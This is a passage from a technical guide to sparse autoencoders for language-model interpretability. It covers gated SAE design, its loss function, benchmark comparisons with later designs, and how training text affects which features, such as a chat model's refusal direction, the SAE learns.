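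The simplest way to measure shrinkage is to compare the norms of the reconstructions and the activations. In the first five layers of Pythia-70M, the reconstructions had 84% to 89% of the original norm. Some of that gap would exist even without a sparsity penalty, because the best imperfect reconstruction is still shorter than its input. Suppose an SAE captures 80% of an activation's squared norm, and the part it misses is at right angles to the reconstruction. The reconstruction then has √0.8, or about 89%, of the original norm, and making it longer would increase the error.

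Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore measure shrinkage with the relative reconstruction bias,

γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂ · x]

where E is the average over tokens. Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the smallest squared error that any single rescaling can achieve. In the 80% example γ is 0.8/0.8 = 1, which means no shrinkage. In the one-latent example with λ = 1 it is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the penalty is responsible. The test kept the latents a trained SAE had selected for each activation, froze the decoder, and adjusted only the magnitudes to reduce the reconstruction error. In an SAE trained with an L1 penalty, the magnitudes rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of its reconstruction gap. In a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, the average magnitude didn't change.

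One could also correct the magnitudes after standard training. Wright and Sharkey found that learning one scaling factor per latent reduced the squared error by 6% and the rise in perplexity by 16%. Fine-tuning the decoder as well increased these reductions to 9% and 24%. They couldn't fine-tune the encoder, because without the sparsity penalty far more latents became active. This correction therefore leaves the encoder's directions unchanged, although the penalty may have biased them too.

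### The gate and the magnitude path

The sign of a standard encoder's output determines whether a latent is active, and its size determines how much of the latent's decoder direction to add. The sparsity penalty is needed for choosing which latents are active, but it only introduces error in the amount added.

A gated encoder computes the two separately:

π = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

f_gate = 1 if π > 0, otherwise 0

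f_mag = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

f = f_gate × f_mag

These operations apply to each latent separately. The gate is a step function, so it outputs a single bit per latent. The latent is on whether π is 0.01 or 100, and f_mag alone sets its activation. The decoder is the same as in a standard SAE.

A second full encoder matrix would increase the size of the SAE by half. With 32,768 latents and activations of 4,096 entries, it would add 134 million weights. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this by tying the two encoder matrices together. Row i of W_mag is row i of W_gate multiplied by exp(r_mag,i), where r_mag is a learned vector with one entry per latent. The exponential is always positive, so for each latent both paths project the activation onto the same direction, but they can differ in scale and offset.

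A standard encoder has one bias per latent. The tied gated encoder has two biases and a scale per latent, so it adds two parameters for each latent. In the example, this adds 65,536 parameters to 268 million, an increase of about 0.02%. Tying the weights did not make the results worse.

### Why the loss has three terms

The obvious way to train this encoder is to keep the standard loss and apply the penalty to f_gate. That would limit the number of active latents directly, but no gradient passes through a step function, so the gate would learn nothing. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this loss instead:

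loss = ‖x − x̂(f)‖² + λ‖ReLU(π)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error, calculated from the gated activations. It trains the decoder and the magnitude path. No sparsity penalty applies to f_mag, so training doesn't push the magnitudes below the values that give the best reconstruction.

The second term makes the gate sparse by penalising the positive part of its pre-activation π. It uses this instead of the step function's output because the step function has no usable gradient. A latent adds nothing to the penalty when its gate is closed, and adds more the further π rises above zero.

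The third term makes the gate useful by measuring how well the decoder can reconstruct x from the same positive parts of π, used as latent activations.

This auxiliary term is necessary, although some readers of the original paper doubted it because nobody uses the reconstruction the term produces. Without it, the gate's bias would get a gradient only from the penalty, which can only push the bias down. Training could then reduce the penalty to zero by making every π negative, which closes all the gates. Tied weights don't prevent this, because the first term then sends a gradient to the shared rows through the magnitude path but still sends none to b_gate.

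Measurements on a related design support this. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained a variant whose latents can also be negative. When they removed the auxiliary term, 98% of the latents died and loss recovered fell to 27%.

Together, the second and third terms are the standard SAE loss, applied to the gate as if it were a standard encoder. Researchers already knew that this loss trains an encoder to detect features reasonably well, although it shrinks their magnitudes. The shrinkage matters less in a gated SAE because only the sign of π affects the output. The argument for this auxiliary task is mainly practical, and others might work better.

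The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which has the decoder's current weights but receives no gradient. Otherwise the decoder would be trained on two sets of activations at once, the full-sized ones from the magnitude path and the shrunken ones from the gate. Freezing it keeps the penalty from affecting the dictionary directly. With tied weights the separation is incomplete, because the penalty still affects the encoder directions that the two paths share.

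### One forward pass

Suppose again that the activation contains one feature of magnitude 1, that its decoder column has length 1, and that λ = 0.4. All the biases are zero.

The gate's part of the loss is (1 − π)² + 0.4π, which is smallest at π = 0.8. This is the same shrinkage as before. Since 0.8 is greater than zero, the gate opens and outputs 1.

The magnitude path takes the same projection, 0.8, and multiplies it by exp(r_mag). The first term of the loss is smallest when the product is 1, so training moves exp(r_mag) to 1.25, which corresponds to r_mag ≈ 0.22. The latent activation is then

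f = 1 × ReLU(1.25 × 0.8) = 1

and the reconstruction is exact. A standard SAE with the same λ would return 0.8.

The total loss is 0.36, made up of 0 for the reconstruction, 0.32 for the penalty and 0.04 for the auxiliary reconstruction. A standard SAE would have the same total, but the 0.04 would be its actual reconstruction error. In the gated SAE, that error affects only the auxiliary reconstruction, which is discarded after training.

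### The same encoder with a single threshold

With tied weights, one can rewrite the two paths as a single encoder with a different activation function. Let

z = W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag

be the input to the magnitude path's ReLU. The gate opens when W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate is positive. Multiplying this condition by exp(r_mag), which can't change its sign, and then adding b_mag to both sides turns it into z > θ, where

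θ = b_mag − exp(r_mag) × b_gate

So the latent activation is z if z is above θ, and zero otherwise. This is the JumpReLU function that several of the released suites use. If θ is zero or negative, as in the worked example, the function reduces to an ordinary ReLU.

In that example, rescaling was enough because the feature always had magnitude 1. If its magnitude varies, no single scale can undo a constant loss, and the two biases become useful. With λ = 0.4, the gate can reach its best value for every magnitude with a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.2. The magnitude path then needs no rescaling or bias, and θ is 0.2.

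| True magnitude | Standard SAE | Gated SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 5 |

Both SAEs miss the weakest feature. A gated SAE discards anything below its threshold θ but doesn't subtract θ from what remains, so its smallest nonzero activation is just above θ. A standard SAE can produce arbitrarily small activations.

This also helps when other features interfere. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a toy example in which the projection onto a feature's direction averages 0 when the feature is absent and 2 when it is present, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A ReLU that starts at 0 measures the feature correctly, but it also fires on half of the tokens that lack the feature. If the ReLU starts at 1 instead, it fires on only 16% of those tokens and still fires on 98% of the tokens that have the feature. But it then subtracts 1 from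 the projection, so 2 becomes 1. Doubling the output corrects this but turns 3 into 4 and 1.5 into 1. A JumpReLU with its threshold at 1 also fires on 16% of the tokens that lack the feature, but it returns 1.5, 2 and 3 unchanged.

The researchers didn't test this picture on a real model. It would explain why the weakest activations of standard SAEs are often hard to interpret, since a ReLU has to let in some noise to avoid distorting the strong activations. Applying a cut-off to a trained standard SAE could remove the weak activations, but the remaining ones would still be too small.

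The jump is a drawback for some later analyses. The integrated gradients method estimates how much each latent contributes to an output by adding up derivatives along a path. These derivatives don't capture the sudden change from 0 to θ, so the estimate can omit it.

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) later trained the single-encoder form directly, with a penalty on the number of active latents. Moving the threshold θ slightly almost never changes the loss for a single activation, so θ gets no gradient. The average loss over many activations does change smoothly, because a few always have pre-activations near θ. Raising θ turns off the latent in those cases, which lowers the penalty by λ each time but usually makes the reconstruction worse. The training code estimates the net effect from the pre-activations in a narrow window around θ. The method needs neither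 a separate gate nor an auxiliary term.

Because of this equivalence, software written for JumpReLU SAEs can run a trained gated SAE. After training, one can compute θ once, discard b_gate and r_mag, and store the gated SAE as a JumpReLU SAE with W_mag as its encoder.

Changing the penalty while keeping the standard encoder can also reduce shrinkage. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied models trained to predict chess and Othello moves. They replaced the sum of latent activations in the penalty with the sum of their p-th powers, and lowered p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 0.2, the penalty pushes down on an activation of 10 only about a sixth as hard as on an activation of 1, whereas an L1 penalty pushes equally hard on both. They started at p = 1 because training with a low p from the start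 tended to get stuck in poor solutions. The same change also works on the penalty in a gated SAE.

### Code and training cost

The following pseudocode computes the loss for one activation. It calculates the shared projection once and uses it for both paths.

```
def gated_loss(x):
    s = W_gate @ (x - b_dec)              # shared projection

    # what the SAE outputs
    pi  = s + b_gate
    mag = relu(exp(r_mag) * s + b_mag)
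    f   = where(pi > 0, mag, 0)
    x_hat = W_dec @ f + b_dec

    # needed only in training
    g = relu(pi)
    x_aux = stop_grad(W_dec) @ g + stop_grad(b_dec)

    return (sum((x - x_hat)**2)
            + lam * sum(g)
            + sum((x - x_aux)**2))
```

As with a standard SAE, the training code has to rescale the columns of W_dec to length 1 after each update. It also has to resample, giving new starting weights to latents that have almost stopped firing. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan et al.) reports that resampling becomes unnecessary if the columns can have any length and the penalty is weighted by their lengths, as in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. The penalty and the auxiliary term must then either both train the decoder or both leave it frozen. If only the penalty trained it, the columns could shrink to reduce the penalty without making the auxiliary reconstruction worse.

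A standard training step runs the encoder and decoder once each. A gated step runs the decoder a second time for the auxiliary term, which increases the compute per update by up to 50%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that total training time usually increased by much less, because much of it was spent generating activations or reading them from disk.

Gating adds little compute when training one SAE at a time, but it adds more when many SAEs share a forward pass. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model, updating one SAE takes about a tenth as much compute as the forward pass, so making that SAE gated adds less than 5% to the total. With 32 SAEs sharing the pass, the updates account for about three quarters of the compute, and gating all of them adds as much as 38% to the total.

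Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues report training times for their gated and standard SAEs together in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the later conference version of the same paper. The times ranged from about 7 hours per SAE on a one-layer model to about 47 hours at layer 27 of Gemma-7B, including the time to generate the activations. Each run used a small group of Google's TPU-v3 chips. The auxiliary term is not needed after training, and a tied gated SAE then takes almost exactly as much compute to run as a standard SAE of the same width.

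## Comparing gated and standard autoencoders

At the same L0, gated SAEs reconstruct activations better than standard ones. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the SAEBench team each found this on different models. It is less clear whether gated latents are easier to understand. Several later designs do at least as well as gated SAEs.

### What a fair comparison needs

Training one SAE of each type is usually not enough to compare the designs, because the two rarely end up with the same L0. If a gated SAE has an L0 of 20 and raises the model's loss by 0.40, and a standard one has an L0 of 30 and raises it by 0.35, neither is clearly better. A comparison requires training several SAEs of each type with different penalties and plotting loss against L0 for each type. The penalty coefficients aren't comparable between types. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got an L0 of 12 from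 a gated SAE with λ = 0.0008 and an L0 of 28 from a standard SAE with λ = 0.00005, partly because they scaled the two losses differently.

It also helps to train every design to the same L0 values. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) adjusts the sparsity coefficient automatically during training. After each batch, the code raises the coefficient if the running average of L0 is above the target and lowers it if the average is below, by up to 0.03% either way. When L0 is moving towards the target, the adjustments are a hundred times smaller so that L0 doesn't overshoot.

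Compute is harder to match. To offset the gated SAE's second decoder pass, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents (196,608 against 131,072 on Gemma-7B). Their appendix text swaps the two widths, but the results tables have them right. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained every design in SAEBench at the same widths and on the same tokens. Matching compute makes more sense when many SAEs share a forward pass. If generating activations takes most of the compute, or if people will store and run the SAEs for a long time, it makes more sense to match width.

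Both types should train on the same text, in the same order and at the same layers, and be scored on text that neither has seen. Running several random seeds per setting would be ideal but takes a lot of compute on a language model. The Gemma-7B results give a rough idea of the noise. Three gated runs at layer 20 with the same penalty and learning rate had L0 values between 28.0 and 29.3, and spliced losses between 2.778 and 2.793. A difference of 0.01 in spliced loss between two designs is therefore very little evidence that one is better.

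A fair comparison also requires training the weaker design well. In the first version of SAEBench, standard SAEs seemed to have less feature absorption, a fault described below, than other SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues then switched to a better training recipe for them and found that standard SAEs had the most absorption. They believe the earlier result came from many dead latents.

### The original results

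Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested gated SAEs on three models. For the smallest, the one-layer GELU-1L, they used MLP neuron activations. They used five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four of Gemma-7B, with separate SAEs for the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output. They trained each Gemma SAE on about 1.2 billion activations and scored all the SAEs on more than a million held-out tokens.

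Gated SAEs did better at every site in Pythia-2.8B, and at all but one of the residual stream and MLP sites in Gemma-7B. At many sites they needed about half the L0 to recover the same share of the loss. The relative reconstruction bias γ, which is below 1 when an SAE shrinks its reconstructions, was close to 1 for gated SAEs. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B it ranged from 0.997 to 1.04 in the gated runs, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 in the standard runs where most latents were alive.

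The Gemma-7B residual-stream results show how much the advantage varies by layer. The table pairs runs with similar losses where possible. The model's loss without an SAE was 2.54.

| Layer | Standard: L0 | Rise in loss | Latents alive | Gated: L0 | Rise in loss | Latents alive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 25.4 | 0.29 | 39% | 4.3 | 0.30 | 98% |
| 13 | 17.5 | 0.65 | 99% | 5.4 | 0.47 | 98% |
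| 20 | 27.8 | 0.49 | 88% | 12.3 | 0.49 | 97% |
| 27 | 63.4 | 3.78 | 3% | 17.3 | 1.82 | 29% |

The two SAEs are most closely matched at layer 20, where both recovered 97.1% of the loss, but the gated one used fewer than half as many active latents. Even so, a 0.49 rise in loss increases perplexity by about 63%, so neither SAE is a close substitute for the real activations.

The sixfold difference at layer 6 probably overstates the effect of gating. The standard SAE was built with 50% more latents than the gated one, but so many were dead that it had only about 76,000 working latents, compared with about 128,000 in the gated SAE. Dead latents can't be the whole explanation, because at layer 13 nearly all latents were alive in both SAEs, and the gated one still damaged the model less with under a third of the L0. At layer 27, near the end of the model, neither design worked well.

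The learning rates may also have made the comparison unfair. On Gemma-7B the gated SAEs used 0.0003 and the standard ones 0.00075 or 0.001, with a rescaled loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw no noticeable effect on the curves from this change and didn't tune the standard SAEs further. Better tuning might have closed some of the gap.

Some SAEs trained on the attention output of layer 27 scored well over 100% on loss recovered. The text used for training and scoring differed from Gemma's own pretraining text, and on it the model predicted better when that attention output was replaced with its average value. A score above 100% is a sign of a problem with the test, not of an unusually good SAE.

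### Why gated SAEs did better

Gating removes shrinkage, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that this accounts for only a small part of its gain over standard training. They took trained standard SAEs on GELU-1L, froze all the weights, and learned only a new scale and offset for the magnitude of each latent. The result has the same form as a gated SAE, but its encoder and decoder directions come from standard training. It had no shrinkage and was slightly better than the standard SAE, but far behind SAEs trained with gating from the start. Most of the improvement must therefore come from learning better directions.

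A further test separated the decoder's directions from the encoder's. The researchers discarded the encoders and used a greedy search called gradient pursuit to choose latents from each trained dictionary. Gated dictionaries had a small but real advantage at most sparsity levels. However, the best standard dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, was roughly as good as the best gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. ​

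Gated encoders also came closer than standard ones to the search's results with the same kind of dictionary, which suggests that gating helps mainly by improving the encoder.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also changed one part of the gated design at a time, again on GELU-1L:

- Letting the auxiliary term train the decoder made the results worse, which supports keeping the penalty's influence away from the dictionary.
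- Removing the learned scale r_mag, so that the two paths could differ only in their biases, made them slightly worse.
- Giving the two paths separate encoder matrices also made them slightly worse, despite the extra weights.

The researchers mention a simpler fix that they didn't test, which is to set every activation below some cut-off to zero. Standard SAEs have many very weak activations that add to L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction, so removing them might narrow the gap. The test with the new scale and offset doesn't rule this out, because the frozen encoder still largely determined which latents were active. A standard SAE with both pruning and rescaling would be a stronger baseline than any in the study.

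### Replications

Anthropic's interpretability team repeated the comparison within a few months and reported it in *Circuits Updates*, a newsletter of preliminary results (Cunningham and Conerly, 2024). The team trained standard, gated and TopK SAEs and plotted squared error against L0. Gated and TopK SAEs performed about equally, and both were much better than standard SAEs, even though the team had spent more effort optimising the standard ones.

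They had to let the auxiliary term train the decoder because their decoder columns could have any length and otherwise kept shrinking. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the same change hurt performance, but they kept their columns at a fixed length, so the two results don't conflict.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also found TopK comparable to gated SAEs at a fixed width, and better than standard SAEs. On the chess and Othello models, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found that gated SAEs performed about as well as standard SAEs whose penalty changes during training (p-annealing), and that both did better than standard SAEs with a constant L1 penalty. Board games are useful tests because the right answers are known, such as which piece is on which square. However, the ranking didn't fully carry over to language, where gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than p-annealed ones in SAEBench.

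### Whether gated latents are easier to interpret

Better reconstruction at the same L0 doesn't guarantee clearer latents. Anthropic had earlier tried replacing the L1 penalty with a tanh function, which improved both L0 and loss recovered, but dropped it because the latents were harder to interpret.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate latents without knowing which type of SAE they came from. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. Raters tried to explain each latent's behaviour, especially on the examples that activated it most, then answered yes, maybe or no to whether it was interpretable. With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than standard ones, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The one-sided p-value was 0.060 for the two models combined, 0.15 for Pythia alone and 0.13 for Gemma alone.

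The study was too small to show whether gated latents are better than standard ones. Its results make it unlikely that gated latents are much worse, and they could be modestly better.

Cunningham and Conerly blindly scored 100 latents on how consistently each fired and how complex its meaning was, and saw no difference between the designs. They also ran 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs through an automated system, in which a language model explains a latent and then predicts its activations. A gated SAE and a TopK SAE scored as well as a standard SAE that had a lower L0 and a far larger reconstruction error.

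Neither group's human ratings provide much evidence about weak activations, where the designs differ most. The DeepMind raters concentrated on the strongest examples. Cunningham and Conerly hid the weakest activations because the pattern of those activations would have revealed the type of SAE.

How often latents fire does differ clearly. Cunningham and Conerly counted the latents above two frequencies:

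| SAE | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

The frequencies of all latents add up to L0, the average number of latents active per token. Even if the standard SAE's 13 most frequent latents were active on every token, at least 21 of its 38 active latents per token would have to be ones that fire on less than 0.1% of tokens. The gated SAE relies much more on moderately common latents, but has few very dense ones. TopK had more trouble with very dense latents. At k = 100, dozens of them fired on more than a tenth of all tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable.

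### Later designs

Four designs have mostly taken the place of gated SAEs.

**TopK** keeps only the k largest latent activations for each token, so it needs no L1 penalty. An auxiliary loss term revives dead latents by training them to reconstruct what the active latents do not.

**BatchTopK** lets the number of latents vary between tokens. It keeps the b × k largest activations across a batch of b tokens, so one token might get 20 latents and another 80. After training, a fixed threshold shared by all latents replaces this selection, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes, so that a token's latents no longer depend on the rest of the batch. The result is a JumpReLU SAE.

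JumpReLU is the single-threshold form of the gated encoder, trained directly with a penalty on the number of active latents (L0). *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) says a major drawback of JumpReLU is that it gives no direct control over L0, so reaching a given value takes a lot of tuning. Gemma Scope 2 largely avoids this problem by penalising the distance from a target L0.

**Matryoshka** SAEs have a dictionary made of nested groups of latents, for example the first 128, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. Each group has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and the loss sums their errors. The early latents therefore tend to learn general concepts and the later ones specific details.

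The nesting is meant to reduce feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for Asia and another for India. Both should be active on the word "India", but the SAE can lower L0 without changing the reconstruction by including the Asia direction in the India latent and leaving the Asia latent off. The Asia latent then unexpectedly fails to activate on "India". In a Matryoshka SAE, the smaller groups have to represent Asia without the India latent, so absorption has less benefit.

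### Gated SAEs in SAEBench

SAEBench has the broadest comparison that includes gated SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and target L0 values from 20 to 640. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

Below an L0 of 100, the designs ranked by loss recovered, from best to worst, were BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and standard. Between 100 and 500, most designs were about equal, and only p-annealing and standard SAEs were clearly behind. The comparison matched width but not compute, so gated SAEs used more compute per training step than standard SAEs and still came fourth below an L0 of 100.

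The other measures give a less uniform picture. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents:

| Measure | What it tests | Gated against standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | Effect of the reconstruction on the model's predictions | Gated better |
| Feature absorption | Whether general latents have unexplained gaps | Gated better, but worse than p-annealing |
| RAVEL | Changing one fact, such as Paris's country, without changing others, such as its language | Gated better |
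| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing gender, for example, from a classifier of professions | Gated better |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one class's latents affects only that class | Gated better |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent identifies a labelled concept | Standard best of all designs at L0 above 200; small differences overall |
| Unlearning | Removing biology knowledge while keeping other knowledge | About equal |
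| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can explain a latent and predict where it fires | No consistent advantage |

At commonly used L0 values, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and at or near the top on sparse probing. The scores of Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and p-annealed SAEs were often hard to tell apart.

Two of these measures, SCR and TPP, now look unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked how much the scores change when the test is repeated on the same SAE, whether they agree with known features in artificial activations, and whether they distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. SCR and TPP failed more than one of these checks at their usual settings, and Chanin advises against using them. SCR, for example, mostly fell as BatchTopK SAEs trained for longer, while reconstruction and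 most other scores improved. Without SCR and TPP, gated SAEs still beat standard ones on three of the six remaining measures.

SAEBench also tests these designs at only one layer per model. When Karvonen and colleagues scored the Gemma Scope SAEs at several depths, the results varied substantially from layer to layer. Anyone training on every layer should repeat a small comparison at an early, a middle and a late layer.

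### Tests with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million artificial activations, using five seeds at each L0 from 15 to 45. They built the activations from 16,384 known feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a more general one is present.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include gated SAEs. The closest substitute is JumpReLU, which performed about as well as BatchTopK. This is only indirect evidence about gated SAEs, because a different training method could find different directions. Standard SAEs did badly on every measure in a version with a deeper hierarchy of features, but they were the best design at recovering the true directions when the strength of each feature varied widely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. If real features vary that much, the usual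 ranking might place standard SAEs too low.

Matryoshka SAEs detected features best, with an F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms) of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97. So even when every feature is a direction, the best of these SAEs makes noticeable mistakes.

The main evidence for gated SAEs is better reconstruction at a given L0, which alone can't establish that they find better features. The most relevant result comes from a different design, Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They had the best reconstructions but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers made the features overlap more, reconstruction improved further and recovery got worse.

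### What people use now

Gated SAEs are uncommon in recent work. The large released suites use JumpReLU or TopK. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) compares standard, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on models up to Qwen3-8B. *AbsTopK* (2025) uses TopK and JumpReLU as baselines, and *Sparse but Wrong* describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art. *C²R* (2026) adds a loss term to BatchTopK to reduce absorption. It reports less absorption than plain BatchTopK and better reconstruction than Matryoshka, which had the least absorption.

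The likely reasons are practical. JumpReLU gives the same kind of encoder without a second decoder pass, and TopK and BatchTopK let people set L0 directly. Once those designs matched or slightly beat gated SAEs on reconstruction, researchers had little reason to keep the more complicated loss, though no experiment had shown a serious fault in the gated design.

Gated SAEs are still used. Researchers studying grammar across languages trained them on Llama-3-8B and the multilingual Aya-23-8B, both in the size range considered here. The sign-aware variant from 2026 also builds on the gated design.

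### Which design to choose

If the choice is only between gated and standard autoencoders, gated ones are better for most purposes. There is strong evidence that they reconstruct activations better, and neither the human ratings nor the automated scores suggest that their latents are harder to interpret.

BatchTopK is probably the best default for a new set of SAEs. It came first in SAEBench at low L0, and it sets L0 directly, which avoids tuning a sparsity penalty for each layer. Trying three penalty coefficients at each of 32 layers would take 96 short runs. JumpReLU is about as good if the training code supports a target L0.

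A Matryoshka SAE makes more sense when the task needs one latent to represent one concept, as in detecting a property or editing a single fact. Its advantage on absorption and RAVEL was clearest with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200. It reconstructs activations somewhat less accurately, and its advantage may be small or absent in narrower SAEs.

Gated SAEs are still a reasonable choice for extending an existing gated set or comparing with earlier gated results. Replacing good gated SAEs with another design isn't worth the compute, particularly at an L0 above 100, where SAEBench found little difference between most designs.

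Standard SAEs are useful as a baseline, for reproducing older work, and for methods such as integrated gradients that have trouble with a sudden jump in activation. For anyone who already has a trained set, fine-tuning it briefly is worth trying before training a new one. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) fine-tuned SAEs from the SAEBench suite on 15 million tokens, 3% of the number used in the original training, with a loss that also penalises changes in the language model's predictions. Standard SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL, while the gains for TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent.

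## Choosing the text: pretraining data, web pages, conversations or a special domain

An SAE can't learn a feature that its training text lacks, as the Arabic script example showed. A feature that is rare in the text may also get no latent of its own, even if the language model uses it constantly in the situations a researcher cares about.

### Why frequency matters

The one-latent calculation used earlier to explain shrinkage also shows why common features come first. Take a standard SAE and a feature of magnitude g that is present on a fraction p of tokens. Without a latent for it, the SAE pays a squared error of g² each time the feature occurs. With a latent at its best activation, g − λ/2, the error and penalty together come to λg − λ²/4. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by

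p × (g − λ/2)²

The reduction in loss from representing a feature is proportional to how often the feature occurs. If one strong feature is 100 times rarer than another, it has to be about ten times as strong to reduce the loss by the same amount. When the width is limited, most latents therefore go to features that are common, strong or both. This calculation ignores overlap between features, but it agrees with what Templeton and colleagues expected from their work on Claude 3 Sonnet. They thought that if a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents for that concept to have its own latent.

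An SAE may still reconstruct at least part of a rare feature that has no latent of its own, either through a broader latent or through small contributions from many latents. In both cases, the SAE fails to serve its purpose for that feature because there is no single latent to look up.

Most general-purpose SAEs are trained on broad text. Common choices are the Pile (a mix of web pages, books, papers and code), SlimPajama (a similar, deduplicated mix) and FineWeb (filtered web pages). Companies that train SAEs on their own models can sample the original pretraining data, as Google and the Qwen Team did.

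An SAE trained only on web pages can perform much worse on text unlike its training data. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on educational web pages in English, using layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B. It explained 72% of the variance on general web text, 57% on chemistry and only 46% on Russian. A Llama Scope SAE at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on SlimPajama, explained 67%, 55% and 66%, respectively. SlimPajama includes Russian Wikipedia articles, which may be why that SAE did better on Russian, though the two models and SAEs also differ in other ways.

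*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that random samples from a large collection generally give better reconstruction, while samples chosen for diversity often give better automated interpretability scores.

### Conversations against the Pile: the refusal direction

The clearest test of how training text affects SAEs used the "refusal direction". Earlier work had found that this single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether chat models decline harmful requests. The direction is the average activation at the last token of harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. A good SAE should be able to express it with a few understandable latents.

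The researchers trained two standard SAEs on the middle of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a model with 24 layers. One learned from the Pile and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and various chat models. Each had 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens, and all other settings were the same. On the usual measures, each SAE did better on its own kind of text:

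| Training text | Test text | L0 | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| Pile | Conversations | 75 | 75.4% | 0.50 |
| Conversations | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.62 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.28 |

The SAEs differed much more on the refusal direction than in variance explained, where the gap of six percentage points seemed tolerable. The researchers ran 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through each SAE and recomputed the refusal direction from the reconstructions. The conversation SAE came closer to the true direction in angle and length, despite using fewer latents per token.

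They then measured how many latents it takes to reconstruct the direction. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts, then fitted the best combination of the top k latents' decoder directions to the target direction. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the conversation SAE.

The conversation SAE's top latents were also easier to understand. The first two fired at the end of harmful requests (one often for sexual content), and the third at the end of harmless ones. In the Pile SAE, the first often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and the second fired on line breaks and sometimes special tokens, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent mentions of harm in general, because it often fired on the dangerous words themselves.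 The frequency argument predicts this, since dangerous words are common in the Pile and harmful instructions to an assistant are rare.

Several controls make the result more convincing:

- The researchers wrapped the Pile text in Qwen's chat format, so both SAEs had seen the special tokens that mark a user's turn. Missing tokens can't explain the difference.
- They trained two more SAEs on the base model, the version before chat training. The base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. For this purpose, the text mattered more than the version of the model.
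- An SAE trained only on the users' prompts, about 100 million tokens, also beat the Pile SAE.

The main weakness is scale, since the model has half a billion parameters and the researchers trained one SAE per dataset, without varying the penalty or the random seed. They suspected that a much wider Pile SAE might find the missing latents, but did not test this.

A reader asked whether the text could be too narrow, for example if it consisted only of refusals. One of the researchers wasn't sure, but guessed that very narrow text would cause more feature splitting, where several latents each represent a special case of one feature. With few concepts to learn, an SAE of the same width would have latents left over for niche combinations. The reader suggested using a narrower SAE in that case. Another risk follows from the SAE's equations. If almost every example is a refusal, the refusal direction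 becomes part of the average activation, so the offset b_dec can absorb it and no latent has to represent it. Text for studying a behaviour should therefore include plenty of examples without it.

### SAEs from base models often work on chat models

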